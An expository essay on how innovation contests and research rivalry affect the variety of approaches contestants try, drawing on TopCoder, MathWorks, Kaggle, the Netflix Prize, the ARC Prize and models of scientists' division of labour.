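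The third row still has three firms, but competition is fiercer. Each earns only £4 million if nobody innovates, two joint innovators earn £20 million each, and three earn £8 million each. Being the only innovator is now more attractive compared with not innovating, and sharing an innovation is less attractive. The firms try more projects and duplicate fewer. Letina proves that both patterns hold generally. However, a merger may leave variety or duplication unchanged, and can increase variety if it makes the firms more efficient.

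In 1998 the US Department of Justice blocked a merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that would have left the Department of Defense with two suppliers of aircraft and electronic systems instead of three. According to Letina, the main worry about innovation was that the merger would reduce the number of different approaches, since the government paid for most of the research anyway.

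Several assumptions explain why stronger rivalry spreads firms across projects here, while contestants for a prize often crowd into the same ones. The most important is that joint success reduces total profit. Two firms that both innovate earn £60 million between them, while one would earn £100 million alone. If they split a fixed prize of £100 million instead, each would receive £50 million, and a second firm would join any project costing less than £500,000, raising the number of duplicated projects from 15 to 25. Konrad's argument that a costly fight over the prize can separate contestants also depends on joint success reducing the total gain.

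In Letina's model, a firm can develop many projects at once, whereas a contestant in Block's model has one attempt and must abandon the most promising approach to try another. Letina's projects are also all equally likely to work, so firms crowd onto some of them because they are cheap, never because they are more promising.

Duplication is also more useful in Letina's model than in a prize contest. When several firms have the innovation, competition between them lowers prices for customers. A prize organiser who needs only one solution gets no such benefit.

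### One prize or several

The simplest reason for a single prize is that it gives contestants the most to gain from having the best entry. Terwiesch and Xu prove that one prize is better than two when contestants are equally able and indifferent to risk. A single prize may not be better when abilities differ, because weaker contestants have little hope of first place and a second prize can keep them trying. Letina and Schmutzler's argument implies that a second prize also makes crowding worse.

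In Ozdenoren and Erkurt's contest with unlimited draws, the division of the prize has little effect on how hard contestants search. A result just good enough to submit will come last, while a draw that beats it is equally likely to take any rank. The gain from another draw therefore depends only on the average prize and the prize for last place. With ten contestants, they would search just as hard whether an organiser gave £100,000 to the winner or divided it among the top nine. Only paying the person who comes last would reduce their effort, because it would reward them for not searching.

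Contestants may also value ranks that carry no money. At TopCoder, only the top two contestants in each room won cash, but the model that Boudreau and colleagues fitted to the scores implies that contestants also cared about finishing fifth or tenth. Public rankings can lead to jobs and status, so a contest with a single cash prize may in effect have several prizes.

The number of prizes can also affect how much risk contestants take. Suppose an organiser has £10,000 to give away. A safe idea has a 50% chance of finishing in the top ten but only a 2% chance of coming first. A bold idea has a 20% chance of finishing in the top ten and a 5% chance of coming first. With ten prizes of £1,000, the safe idea earns £500 on average and the bold one £200. With a single prize of £10,000, the safe idea earns £200 and the bold one £500.

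A single prize can therefore encourage boldness, but entries that differ from existing work do not necessarily differ from each other. If ten teams submitted the same new idea, each entry would be novel, but the organiser would have only one approach. To find out whether a single prize leads contestants to try different approaches, a researcher would have to compare the entries in each contest with one another.

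## What contestants see of each other's work during a contest

An organiser also decides how much contestants can see of each other's work before the deadline. Boudreau and Lakhani (2015), in *“Open” disclosure of innovations, incentives and follow-on reuse*, distinguish final disclosure, where work stays private until it is finished, as with patents and journal articles, from intermediate disclosure, where rivals can see work in progress. The laboratories of the Human Genome Project, for example, agreed to publish DNA sequences within 24 hours of finding them.

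Intermediate disclosure saves repeated effort because contestants can build on the best work so far and see what has failed. But it can also lead them to try fewer approaches. Suppose approach A yields an entry that scores 60 after one day but never more than 70, while approach B yields 40 after one day and 100 after two weeks. If contestants can't see each other's entries, some of those who start on B will probably stay with it, and one of them may reach 100. If they can, everyone on B will see after one day that A is ahead. They may all switch to A, and then no entry will score above 70.

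Contestants could also use what they see to choose different approaches from their rivals, like the treasure hunters who avoid ground that a rival has searched. Boudreau and Lakhani considered this possibility but predicted that contestants would converge, since industries have tended to settle on one dominant design. They also expected contestants to make less effort if rivals could copy their ideas immediately.

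### What the organiser reveals about each approach

Contestants may choose the same approach even if they see only a hint about which is best. *Diversification and information in contests* (Lemus and Temnyalov, 2023) models an organiser who can publish the result of an imperfect test before contestants choose an approach. In a prediction contest, where contestants write programs to forecast something such as customers' film ratings, the organiser does this by choosing which data to release. Contestants try different methods on the data and favour those that do well.

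In the model, exactly one approach is right, and each contestant can divide their spending among several. A contestant's chance of winning is their share of all the spending on the right approach. With M contestants and a prize V, total spending on an approach that has probability θ of being right is

θ × V × (M − 1) / M.

Four contestants competing for an £80,000 prize spend £60,000 between them. If two approaches are equally likely to be right, they spend £30,000 on each. If a test shows that one approach has a 70% chance of being right, they spend £42,000 on it and £18,000 on the other.

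The organiser benefits only from work on the right approach, and each extra pound spent there adds less than the one before. Suppose spending x on the right approach is worth £1 million × (1 − e^(−x/£10,000)) to the organiser, before deducting the prize. The table shows the effect of tests of different accuracy when the approaches start out equally likely to be right.

| Chance that the test is right | Spending on the favoured approach | Spending on the other | Organiser's average gain |
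|---|---|---|---|
| No test | £30,000 | £30,000 | £950,000 |
| 70% | £42,000 | £18,000 | £940,000 |
| 80% | £48,000 | £12,000 | £933,000 |
| 90% | £54,000 | £6,000 | £941,000 |
| 95% | £57,000 | £3,000 | £960,000 |
| 100% | £60,000 | £0 | £998,000 |

A perfect test is well worth publishing, but a test that is right 80% of the time is worse than none because contestants respond to it too strongly. After a test that is right 70% of the time, the organiser would like them to spend about £34,000 on the favoured approach, which would raise the average gain to £954,000. They spend £42,000 because their expected winnings from an approach rise in proportion to its chance of being right, and they have no reason to care that the organiser gains less and less from additional work on it.

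Lemus and Temnyalov find that the organiser should withhold weak information about equally promising approaches if the value of extra spending falls quickly enough. If f(x) is the value of spending x on the right approach, the condition is that −x f″(x)/f′(x), which economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion, exceeds 2 when contestants divide their spending equally. In the example, this coefficient is x/£10,000, which comes to 3. With a prize of £40,000 it would be 1.5, and publishing the 70% test would raise the average gain from £777,000 to £792,000. Large prizes and large numbers of contestants both increase total spending, so they tend to strengthen the case for secrecy.

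Information can also correct existing crowding. Suppose contestants are initially 80% sure of approach A, and the organiser gets £933,000 on average. If a test leaves them 50% sure of A a quarter of the time and 90% sure otherwise, the average rises to £943,000.

These results would be hard to apply exactly, because nobody knows f in advance. If f(x) were proportional to the square root of x, contestants would respond too weakly to information and the organiser should always reveal as much as possible. Controlling information may still be more practical than Block's separate prizes for each approach. Lemus and Temnyalov say that virtually no real contest makes its prize depend on the approach.

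### An experiment with open and closed code

Boudreau and Lakhani tested the effect of showing contestants each other's work in a two-week contest on TopCoder, the programming platform that also supplied the evidence on contest size. The problem came from Harvard Medical School. Immune cells build antibody genes by joining short segments of DNA, with random changes along the way. Contestants had to write a program to identify, as quickly and accurately as possible, the segments used in each of 100,000 genes. The organisers removed all the biology from the problem statement, leaving a puzzle about strings of letters (Lakhani, Boudreau, Loh and colleagues, 2013, *Prize-based contests can provide solutions to computational biology problems*).

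The contest attracted 733 people from 69 countries, about half of them professionals and the rest students. The researchers ranked them by TopCoder skill rating, took them three at a time from the top, and randomly sent one of each three to each group:

- In the closed group (final disclosure), contestants saw only their own code.
- In the open group (intermediate disclosure), contestants could read every program as soon as its author submitted it.
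- In the mixed group, code was private for the first week and open for the second.

Even the closed group could see rivals' scores and rankings, so the experiment measures the effect of seeing rivals' code when their scores are already public.

Each group had $1,000 in prizes a week. In the closed group, the top five contestants shared all of it, with $500 for first place. In the open group, the top five shared half, and the other half went to the people whose earlier code they said they had used.

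| | Closed | Mixed | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 245 | 244 | 244 |
| People who submitted code | 46 | 43 | 33 |
| Average hours worked (self-reported) | 14.1 | not given | 10.0 |
| Submissions | 319 | 236 | 99 |
| Submissions per active contestant | 6.9 | 5.5 | 3.0 |
| Different approaches | 27 | 25 | 19 |
| Best final score | 71 | 83 | 100 |
| 90th percentile score | 47 | 61 | 94 |
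| Median score | 13 | 24 | 11 |

The open group produced the best program with less than a third as many submissions as the closed group. (Boudreau and Lakhani report 3.9 submissions per active contestant for the open group, but their totals give 3.0.) The difference in the number of people taking part is less certain. Boudreau and Lakhani describe it as significant, but a simple test that ignores skill ratings suggests chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in nine.

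The figures for hours are also uncertain, since only 60% of active contestants answered the survey. Lakhani and colleagues report an average of 22 hours across all three groups. For that to be consistent with the averages for the other two groups, contestants in the mixed group would have had to average about 40 hours.

### Counting the approaches

Three computer scientists read all 654 submissions and recorded which of ten basic techniques each one used. Boudreau and Lakhani treat each combination of techniques as a separate approach and count 56 across the experiment. Two years earlier, Lakhani and colleagues counted 89 in the same submissions. The figures for the three groups allow at most 71, the total if no two groups shared an approach, so the 89 must come from a different way of counting.

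Both counts divide approaches very finely. A program that only adds a trick for faster arithmetic to an existing one could count as a new approach. But the two programs would share most of their weaknesses, so an organiser worried about dead ends would gain little from having both. The counts are better for comparing the groups than for measuring how many distinct ideas the contest produced.

The open group tried 30% fewer approaches than the closed group, but it also had 28% fewer active contestants. The two groups tried almost the same number of approaches per active contestant, 0.58 in the open group and 0.59 in the closed one. Lower participation could therefore explain the lower total.

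The distribution of submissions is better evidence of convergence. Boudreau and Lakhani measured it with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the squares of each approach's share of submissions. The index was 0.099 in the closed group and 0.149 in the open one, the same as if submissions had been divided equally among about ten approaches in the closed group and seven in the open one. The open group had fewer submissions, but that alone would not raise the index by nearly this much.

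Contestants in the open group also converged on good approaches. Every submission in that group used an approach from the top half of Boudreau and Lakhani's ranking, which ordered all the approaches by the best score anyone achieved with them. Open-group contestants tried slightly fewer approaches each, an average of 1.67 compared with 1.96 in the closed group.

### Why the open group scored higher

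Good programs combined several techniques. Lakhani and colleagues found that each extra technique in a program was associated with about 85 more points on the contest's original scoring scale. A contestant in the open group who wanted to combine five techniques could take four from rivals' programs and add one, while a contestant in the closed group had to think of all five or find them outside the contest.

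Of the 33 people who submitted code in the open group, 30 read other people's programs, and they read an average of 34 each. They looked most often at early and high-scoring programs. Most scores in the open group then rose together, close to the best score so far, while scores in the closed group went up and down with no common pattern. The closed group's 319 submissions included a lot of work on approaches that contestants would have ruled out after a quick look at the best program.

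The benefits went mainly to the strongest entries. The median score was slightly lower in the open group than in the closed one, but the 90th-percentile score was twice as high. The lower median matters little to an organiser who needs only one good program.

An organiser might hope to get diversity by keeping work private at first, and then the benefits of copying by opening it up. The mixed group kept almost as many contestants and approaches as the closed group, and had the highest median score of the three groups. Its best score was higher than the closed group's but well below the open group's.

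The study had only one group of each kind, which is a serious weakness when contestants can copy each other. A single good program on the first day can raise the scores of a whole open group, and a misleading one can lead everyone to pursue a poor approach. The 33 active contestants in the open group are therefore not 33 independent pieces of evidence. Boudreau and Lakhani accepted this weakness because they wanted each group to be large enough to show how a whole population of contestants behaves.

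First place was also worth twice as much in the closed group, and contestants in the open group could earn money by supplying ideas to others. Because the prize rules differed, the experiment can't separate their effect from the effect of seeing code, particularly on effort. More than 40 people in the open group read rivals' code but never submitted any of their own. What they saw may have discouraged some of them, while others may only have been curious.

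The problem suited open work. Software scored every program precisely, so contestants knew at once which ones were worth copying, and they could improve a working program in small steps. They gained by all pursuing the same good approach. Eight submissions reached an accuracy of 80%, close to the theoretical limit for the data, so by the end a new approach could have added little except speed.

If the best early programs had used an approach with a low ceiling, like A in the earlier example, the same behaviour could have kept the open group from finding anything better. Results from one problem cannot show how often this happens, or what contestants would do without a reliable score. Without one, they might copy whatever was most persuasive or came from the best-known rival. Boudreau and Lakhani warn against assuming that open contests generally produce better results. They consider the more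 general finding to be the trade-off between reusing ideas and keeping up effort and experimentation.

### Contests where everyone can copy the leader

The software company MathWorks ran open contests for 14 years, which gives a much longer record of what contestants do when they can copy. *Innovation and cumulative culture through tweaks and leaps in online programming contests* (Miu, Gulley and colleagues, 2018) analysed 19 of these contests, which averaged 120 participants and about 2,400 entries each. Contestants had a week to write a program in MATLAB, the company's programming language, for a problem too hard to solve exactly in the time available. Once a program had a score, everyone could read it, change it and submit the result as their own entry.

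Contestants copied a great deal when they could see each other's programs. At least half the lines of code were new in only 3.8% of entries. On a scale from 0 to 1 based on the lines two programs had in common, half of all entries scored above 0.9 against the current leader. But when contestants could see only their own programs, most pairs of entries had very little in common. The variety of code in use fell as each contest went on.

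This copying produced rapid progress. The best program at the end of a contest scored on average 40 times better than the first entry. Most contestants copied from only a few recent programs, but each of those already contained pieces of many earlier ones, so successful entries contained lines that originally came from an average of 19 people.

Miu and colleagues divide entries into tweaks, which make small changes to the leading program, and leaps, which differ greatly from it. Tweaks outnumbered leaps by two or three to one among all entries, but by 16 to one among those that took the lead. Leaps were therefore much less likely to take the lead, but those that did improved the score by about 11 times as much, on average, as tweaks that did. By these figures, leaps contributed roughly two fifths of the total improvement.

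An open contest gives contestants little reason to try a new approach. Someone who spends three days on one has to beat a program that dozens of people have been improving in the meantime. If the new program comes second, others may ignore it even if it has more room for improvement. If it takes the lead, a rival can overtake it within hours by making a small change. Miu and colleagues warn that contestants may continue with an inferior approach because so much work has already gone into it.

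From 2004, MathWorks kept work private for the first two days of each contest. On the first day, called "darkness", contestants received no scores. On the second, called "twilight", they learned only how their own entries ranked. All programs and scores became public on the third day. Miu and colleagues analysed only the public stage of these contests, so their results don't show whether the private days led to more diversity or better programs by the end.

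Openness did not noticeably discourage effort in the MathWorks contests. According to *Flexible learning, rather than inveterate innovation or copying, drives cumulative knowledge gain*, a later study of the same contests, participants submitted an average of 21 entries each. They competed mainly for reputation. The prizes were items such as T-shirts, with small awards for leading on a particular day or making the day's biggest improvement. Contestants lose less from being copied when there is no large prize and their name appears beside every advance. But MathWorks ran no closed contests for comparison, and the number of entries may exaggerate the effort because tweaking a program takes much less work than writing a new one.

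*Searching Together Versus Searching Apart* compares teams on Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, with similar groups whose members worked separately. The teams explored less but made more attempts. Exploration and the number of attempts were both associated with better performance, so the better arrangement depends on which matters more for a given problem.

The Kaggle result matches the TopCoder experiment on exploration but not on effort. The most likely reason for the difference in effort is that Kaggle teammates split any prize they win, so a member who shares a good idea also benefits from it. Contestants in TopCoder's open group had to share their ideas with competitors.

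### Scores and rankings without the work

Many contests publish a leaderboard, a running list of contestants' scores, but keep the entries private. Contestants can see the best score but not the method behind it, so they can't copy that method. Seeing the score can still affect whether they keep trying.

A leaderboard can discourage contestants who are far behind and encourage those who are close, so theory alone does not predict its overall effect. In *Dynamic Tournament Design*, Lemus and Marshall (2020) fitted a model of contestants' decisions to data from Kaggle contests, used it to simulate contests without a leaderboard, and also ran competitions among students. Bossard, Möller and Roux (2026), in *Procuring New Ideas*, report Lemus and Marshall's estimate that Kaggle would receive 21% fewer submissions without its leaderboard. They also cite a laboratory experiment by Hudja and colleagues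 (2025), in which a leaderboard could reduce investment.

Bossard and colleagues explain the disagreement by the size of the prize relative to the cost of trying. In their model, two contestants each start with one idea and can pay for a second, drawn independently from the same pool. The best idea wins. Before deciding whether to pay, contestants learn either nothing about their rival, only who is ahead, or their rival's exact score.

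Suppose a second idea costs £10,000, the prize is £40,000 and contestants see exact scores. The contestant who is behind needs at least a one-in-four chance of beating the leader to justify the cost, so they try again only if the leader's idea is outside the top quarter of possible ideas. They therefore try again 56% of the time. The leader may win without a second idea, so they try again only if their first is in the bottom 29% of possible ideas. Because the leader's idea is the better of two, this happens only 9% of the time. On average, each contestant has a 32% chance of paying for a second idea. The same calculation gives the following chances for other prizes and rules.

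| Prize | No information | Ranking only | Exact scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| £100,000 | 65% | 63% | 56% |
| £40,000 | 40% | 42% | 32% |
| £20,000 | 0% | 0% | 12.5% |

When the prize is large, most contestants would try again even without information about their rivals, so that information mainly gives them reasons to stop. A leader learns that they are ahead, and a follower may learn that the leader is out of reach. When the prize is small, nobody would try again without encouragement, which can come from learning that a rival's score is low. Rankings work best for medium-sized prizes, because they encourage the contestant who is behind without revealing that the leader's score is very high.

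Bossard and colleagues tested these predictions in a laboratory at the University of Hamburg in 2025. Each participant played 60 short tournaments under one of the three rules, with the same ratios of cost to prize as in the table. Each idea was a random number from 1 to 10. As predicted, investment depended less on the prize when contestants had more information. It rose about a third less steeply with the prize under exact scores than under rankings.

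However, the experiment did not support the prediction that rankings would be best for medium prizes. Participants who saw exact scores invested more than the model predicted, especially when their scores were close. The gap should not have mattered, because a second idea was drawn independently of the first. But followers who were only slightly behind tried harder, and leaders responded by investing more. This makes exact scores more attractive to an organiser than the theory suggests.

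These results concern the number of attempts, not their diversity. Each new idea in the laboratory was an independent draw, so more attempts meant a wider search. In a real contest, someone who sees that they are narrowly behind may make small changes to their current entry instead of trying a different approach. TopCoder's closed group tried 27 approaches with a leaderboard in view, so public scores do not prevent diversity. But every group had a leaderboard, so the experiment can't show whether public scores reduced diversity.

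Whether it is best to release information may also change during a contest. *Prizes and Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Ely, Georgiadis and Rayo, 2026) studies an organiser who wants contestants to make as much effort as possible when success comes at random. The organiser does best by giving no feedback at first and then announcing each success immediately. The prize works like a raffle in which those who succeed early receive more tickets. Contestants work throughout the silent phase, but once announcements begin, each continues only until they succeed.

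## How much repetition has been counted in real contests

Theory gives several reasons why contestants might choose the same approach, but few researchers have counted how often they do. Counting requires someone to read all the entries, including the failures, and decide which ones are the same.

Kornish and Ulrich (2011), in *Opportunity Spaces in Innovation*, knew of no earlier count of repeated ideas. They collected 1,368 ideas, such as a dating service that would seat single people together on planes. The ideas came from five groups of students taking courses in product development and innovation, about half of whom were mid-career professionals. Most students submitted five ideas each, without seeing anyone else's, and described each one in a few sentences.

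### Deciding when two ideas are the same

A set of 290 ideas contains 41,905 pairs, too many to compare one at a time, so Kornish and Ulrich used 230 lists of about 75 ideas each. A rater grouped the similar ideas on each list, then marked any that were "identical or essentially identical". The lists overlapped, so about four raters saw each pair on average. Kornish and Ulrich counted a pair as the same idea if at least 70% of the raters who saw it marked it as identical, and they also tried a threshold of 50%.

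A chain of matching pairs can link entries that are not similar. At the looser threshold, one chain connected a combined backpack and umbrella to a hands-free coffee sleeve. Kornish and Ulrich therefore treated a group of entries as one idea only if every pair in the group matched.

| What students had to propose | Ideas | Repeats, 70% threshold | Repeats, 50% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| New ventures | 232 | 5% | 18% |
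| Web-based products | 249 | 4% | 13% |
| Products for students, 2008 | 290 | 7% | 13% |
| Products for students, 2009 | 286 | 7% | 19% |
| Classroom technologies | 311 | 13% | 31% |

The narrowest brief, classroom technologies, produced the most repetition. Even there, the stricter threshold leaves 271 distinct ideas out of 311.

These low figures are consistent with the models of crowding. A student with five ideas to submit could include the obvious one and four others, since a few sentences take little effort to write. A contestant who has the resources for only one research project has to give up the most promising approach to try a different one. The counts measure how often people think of the same idea, and people may invest in the same idea much more often than that.

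### Estimating how many ideas are left

Kornish and Ulrich also used the repeats to estimate how many ideas nobody had submitted yet. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. If they put each fish back after catching it and keep catching the same ones, the lake probably holds few fish.

Suppose there are T possible ideas and each is equally likely to occur to someone. After n submissions, the chance that the next idea is new is e^(−n/T). The average number of distinct ideas among N submissions is then

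u = T(1 − e^(−N/T)).

An organiser who has counted N and u can solve for T.

Suppose 100 submissions contain 90 distinct ideas. If ten of the 4,950 pairs of submissions match, that is one pair in 495, which suggests about 500 possible ideas. The formula gives 466, which is slightly lower because an idea submitted three times makes three matching pairs but only two repeats. The next submission has an 81% chance of being new, and another hundred would add about 73 new ideas.

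A small change in the count can change the estimate a lot. If 95 of the 100 ideas were distinct, the estimate would be 966, more than twice as high. Kornish and Ulrich estimate about 1,100 possible ideas for classroom technologies and between 2,000 and 2,800 for each of the other sets. The margins of error are wide. For new ventures, the 95% interval runs from 1,205 to 3,704.

Some ideas are also more popular than others, which makes repeats more common and the estimated total too low. Allowing for this raised the estimates by 4% to 10%. A more basic limit is that T covers only the ideas that similar people would eventually produce. If a group's training keeps all its members from thinking of an approach, counting repeats won't show that the approach is missing.

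### How finely to sort entries

The amount of repetition depends heavily on what counts as the same idea. Kornish and Ulrich also sorted the ideas into groups that met the same need, such as carrying particular items on a trip, and into broader categories, such as travel. The table shows the results for the 290 product ideas from 2008. The formula above gives the first two totals, and the last two allow for some groups being more popular than others.

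| How ideas are sorted | Distinct groups found | Repeats | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identical, 70% threshold | 271 | 7% | 2,115 |
| Identical, 50% threshold | 252 | 13% | about 1,000 |
| Same need | 147 | 49% | 225 |
| Same category | 88 | 70% | 103 |

The students had found about an eighth of the possible ideas under the strictest definition and 85% of the categories under the broadest. An organiser could use the first figure to argue for a much larger contest, or the second to argue for ending this one, though both come from the same entries.

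An organiser worried about dead ends should group entries that would fail for the same reason. Ten entries may differ in every detail and still depend on the same assumption. If that assumption is false, they all fail, as ten identical entries would. The organisers of the ELK contest in alignment research sorted proposals into families in roughly this way.

This kind of sorting requires knowing why entries would fail, which may not be clear until someone has solved the problem. Even experts who sort entries only by technique can disagree about how fine the categories should be. The two published counts of approaches in TopCoder's antibody-gene contest, both based on the same submissions, were 56 and 89.

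### The Netflix Prize

In 2006 Netflix offered $1 million for a program that predicted its customers' film ratings with 10% less error than its own system. Once a team passed that mark, the others had 30 days to beat its result. Netflix also offered annual progress prizes of $50,000, whose winners had to publish their methods.

The leading teams converged on combining many models. BellKor, a team from AT&T Labs, won the 2007 progress prize by blending 107 sets of predictions, which reduced the error by 8.43%. Many of the models behind these predictions were versions of the same few methods with different settings. Netflix's engineers later identified the two best methods in the blend, which reduced the error by 6.3% and 5.5% on their own and by about 7.5% together. That was nearly nine tenths of the reduction achieved with all 107 sets.

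Blending works because models that make different mistakes partly cancel each other's errors, so a team gained from having varied models even if every leading team was blending. Rivals merged for the same reason. Three teams formed BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, and members of many others formed The Ensemble. Both cut the error by 10.06% on the final test in 2009, and BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won because it submitted 20 minutes earlier.

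Published results helped methods spread. A contestant using the name Simon Funk described one of the two main methods on his blog within months of the start, and the progress-prize reports gave rivals further details. This probably saved other teams a lot of repeated work. But teams may have started blending without having read about it, because it was already a standard technique and they could see from their own tests that it reduced the error.

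### The ARC Prize

The ARC Prize is a contest for programs that solve visual puzzles. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the program must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The 2025 contest received 15,154 entries from 1,455 teams, according to the organisers' report, *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026).

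The best entries in both 2024 and 2025 used test-time training, in which a program briefly retrains its model on each new puzzle's examples before answering. The 2025 winner, NVARC, scored 24.03%. It built on the 2024 winning entry, by a team called the ARChitects, and trained its model on large numbers of artificial puzzles. The ARChitects had switched to a different kind of model, which repeatedly revises its answer, and came second with 16.53%. The two winning entries were alike partly because NVARC reused a rival's design and partly because that design was very good.

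The contest also gives prizes for papers, and these went to more varied methods. One winner used a network with only 7 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and scored 8% on the 2025 puzzles. Another trained a network from scratch on each puzzle and scored 4%. A third improved a language model by training it on its own attempts to write puzzle-solving programs. The best paper earned $50,000, twice the prize for the top score, so contestants had a reason to develop an unusual method even if it was unlikely to get the top score.

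In 2026 the organisers added a contest in which programs play unfamiliar video games without instructions. ARC Prize (2026), the foundation that runs the contests, described the three leading entries halfway through. The winner, Tufa Labs, had its model write and run code to play each game. The second and third entries both looked at pictures of the game and chose actions from a fixed format. They shared this format because they had started from the same official template, but both had also replaced the template's language model with Gemma-4-31B. One team may have followed the other, or both may have found that this model worked better. The foundation then encouraged newcomers to start by copying a template or one of the winning entries.

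The final results came out on December 4, 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored above 85% on the grid puzzles, with Fields Model the highest at 91.25%. Tufa Labs and Fields Model took the first two places in both contests. Faisal attributes the progress to symbolic reasoning, which works with explicit rules, and to adapting programs to each puzzle, but each description could cover several approaches. A small model trained from scratch scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, higher than the 2025 winner's score on a different set of puzzles. Teams had therefore continued to improve at least one alternative to large pretrained models.

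Contestants still reuse earlier work openly. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (2026) thanks NVARC for releasing its code and trained model. According to *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (2026), competitive entries increasingly resemble pipelines that combine artificial training data, model adaptation, search and answers from several models. Two such entries might share three of these parts and differ completely in the fourth, so it is hard to say whether they use the same approach.

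### Why winners' reports mislead

Winning entries can look alike even when contestants have tried many different approaches. Suppose 100 contestants divide evenly among ten approaches, and one approach always scores 20 points more than the others. The top ten entries will all use that approach, and someone who read only the reports on those entries would wrongly conclude that everyone had chosen it.

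The opposite mistake is also possible. Suppose 90 of 100 contestants choose the same approach and it fails, while the other ten each try a different one that works. The top ten entries then use ten different approaches, and readers of the reports can't tell that 90% of contestants did the same thing.

The five teams that won prizes for their scores in the 2025 ARC Prize were about 0.3% of those that entered. Adding the winners of the paper prizes does not make the sample representative, because the judges rewarded novelty and so chose unusual methods. Judging all entrants by the top scores therefore tends to exaggerate how much their methods converged, and judging them by the winning papers tends to exaggerate how diverse they were.

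Winners also have reasons to emphasise what is new in their work. NVIDIA, which employed the NVARC team, called the team's result a breakthrough in economical reasoning, while Chollet and colleagues say the same entry built on the previous year's winner.

### Telling the causes apart

Contestants may converge because they discover that one approach works best, because they copy each other, or because they start with the same ideas. These causes have different remedies. Hiding entries, for example, would reduce copying but would not stop contestants from starting with the same ideas.

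Kornish and Ulrich's two sets of product ideas show that separate groups can produce similar ideas without copying each other. Different students answered the same brief in 2008 and 2009. In both years, about 5% of the ideas concerned bathrooms, 10–15% food and drink, and 2–3% carrying small items such as keys. The students may have picked up some of these themes from the course. The first group also had many ideas about cycling, while the second had almost none.

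Students also gave higher ratings, on average, to ideas that had more similar ideas among the submissions. This effect was significant in five of ten tests, and no test found a significant effect in the other direction. The relationship was very weak, and the raters belonged to the same groups that had proposed the ideas, so their shared tastes could explain both why an idea was common and why they liked it.

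Dated submissions would help identify copying. If two teams used the same method before either had published it, they probably found it separately. But dates are not always conclusive. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray, the opening example in Ganguli, Lin and colleagues (2023), both filed papers for a telephone on February 14, 1876, and historians still argue about whether Bell saw Gray's. Shared details that serve no purpose, such as the same programming mistake, are stronger evidence of copying than a shared general method.

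Rejected entries would show whether a popular approach is better. Suppose 80 contestants tried approach A and 20 tried approach B, and four of the five winners used A. Both approaches won 5% of the time, so A had more winners only because more contestants tried it, which no one could tell from the winning entries alone.

A final entry doesn't show which approaches a contestant tried and abandoned. If most teams submit the same approach, they may have tried alternatives and dropped them after poor results, or they may have chosen it from the start without trying the alternatives. Records of failed attempts would help show which happened. For example, Tufa Labs reported that hand-written tools had made its game-playing model worse. An organiser could ask every contestant for a list of failed attempts, but contestants who planned to enter the next round would have a reason to keep theirs from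 rivals.

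## Shared literature and shared AI models as causes of similar entries

Contestants who never see each other's entries may still start with the same ideas. People in a specialised field have usually read the same papers, and many now ask the same few AI models for suggestions. Letina and Schmutzler expected disagreement among contestants to produce some diversity even under a fixed prize, but shared sources reduce that disagreement.

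### Credit for being first

Philosophers of science have studied a similar problem. If all scientists see the same evidence and each works on the theory they think most likely, they will all work on the same one. Yet the community would usually do better if a few of them worked on less likely theories. In 1990, Philip Kitcher called this spread of effort the division of cognitive labour.

Suppose one of two theories is right, A with probability 70% or B with probability 30%. Eight scientists each choose a theory to work on, and anyone who works on the right one has a 50% chance of making a discovery. Everyone who succeeds is equally likely to be first and get the credit. If all eight follow the evidence, they choose A. If they care about credit, some choose B, because one scientist working alone on B has a 15% chance of getting the credit, compared with under 9% for each of eight on A.

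| What the scientists do | Number on A | Number on B | Chance of a discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on the likelier theory | 8 | 0 | 69.7% |
| Seek credit | 6 | 2 | 91.4% |
| Follow the best allocation | 5 | 3 | 94.1% |

Kitcher argued, as did Michael Strevens in 2003, that science already divides its labour in this way by rewarding whoever succeeds first. Zollman points out in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* that this solution relies, awkwardly, on some scientists working on theories they believe to be wrong.

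In the example, the reward for priority works well partly because only one theory can be right, so a scientist who succeeds with B never shares the credit with anyone working on A. The scientists also need to know roughly how many others are working on each theory. Contestants who rely on published papers see what people were doing a year or two ago, which may be a poor guide to what their rivals are doing now.

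### How shared results can end a good line of research

Zollman looks for a way to keep scientists on different theories without asking anyone to work on one they doubt. He uses a model by the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal, which has the following rules:

1. Researchers choose between an old treatment, whose success rate they know, and a new one that may be slightly better or slightly worse.
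2. Each researcher has their own estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better, and uses whichever treatment they currently think is best.
3. Only trials of the new treatment provide information about it.
4. After each round, researchers see their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to, and revise their estimates by Bayes' rule.

The process ends when nobody uses the new treatment any more, or when everyone is more than 99.99% sure that it is better.

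Zollman's example has four researchers, A to D. The new treatment is better, but C and D, the two who try it, both get slightly disappointing results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment was better and a 60% chance if it was worse, so each multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two thirds. The table shows each researcher's estimate of the probability that the new treatment is better.

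| Researcher | At the start | Treatment used | If they see only their own result | If they see both results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 33% | 18% |
| B | 49% | Old | 49% | 30% |
| C | 51% | New | 41% | 32% |
| D | 66% | New | 56% | 46% |

If the researchers share their results, all four estimates fall below 50% and nobody tries the new treatment again. The mistake is permanent because using the old treatment gives them no information about the new one. Two disappointing results in a row have a 16% chance of occurring even though the new treatment is better.

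If D had not heard about C's result, D would have run another trial. That trial would have had a 60% chance of an encouraging result, which would have brought D's estimate back to 66%.

The four researchers also try the new treatment only because their initial estimates of it differ. The average of those estimates is 49.75%. If they had all read the same review article and adopted that figure, nobody would have tried the new treatment.

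Zollman simulated larger groups, with 10,000 runs for each arrangement. In one arrangement, the researchers formed a ring and each saw only the results of their two neighbours. In another, everyone saw everyone's results. Researchers in the ring were more likely to settle on the better treatment at every group size he studied, but they took longer. He also tested every possible network of six researchers. Depending on the network, the researchers found the better treatment in 80% to 90% of runs, and the most reliable networks generally had few links. In a sparse network, unlucky results discourage only a few researchers, and the others keep collecting evidence.

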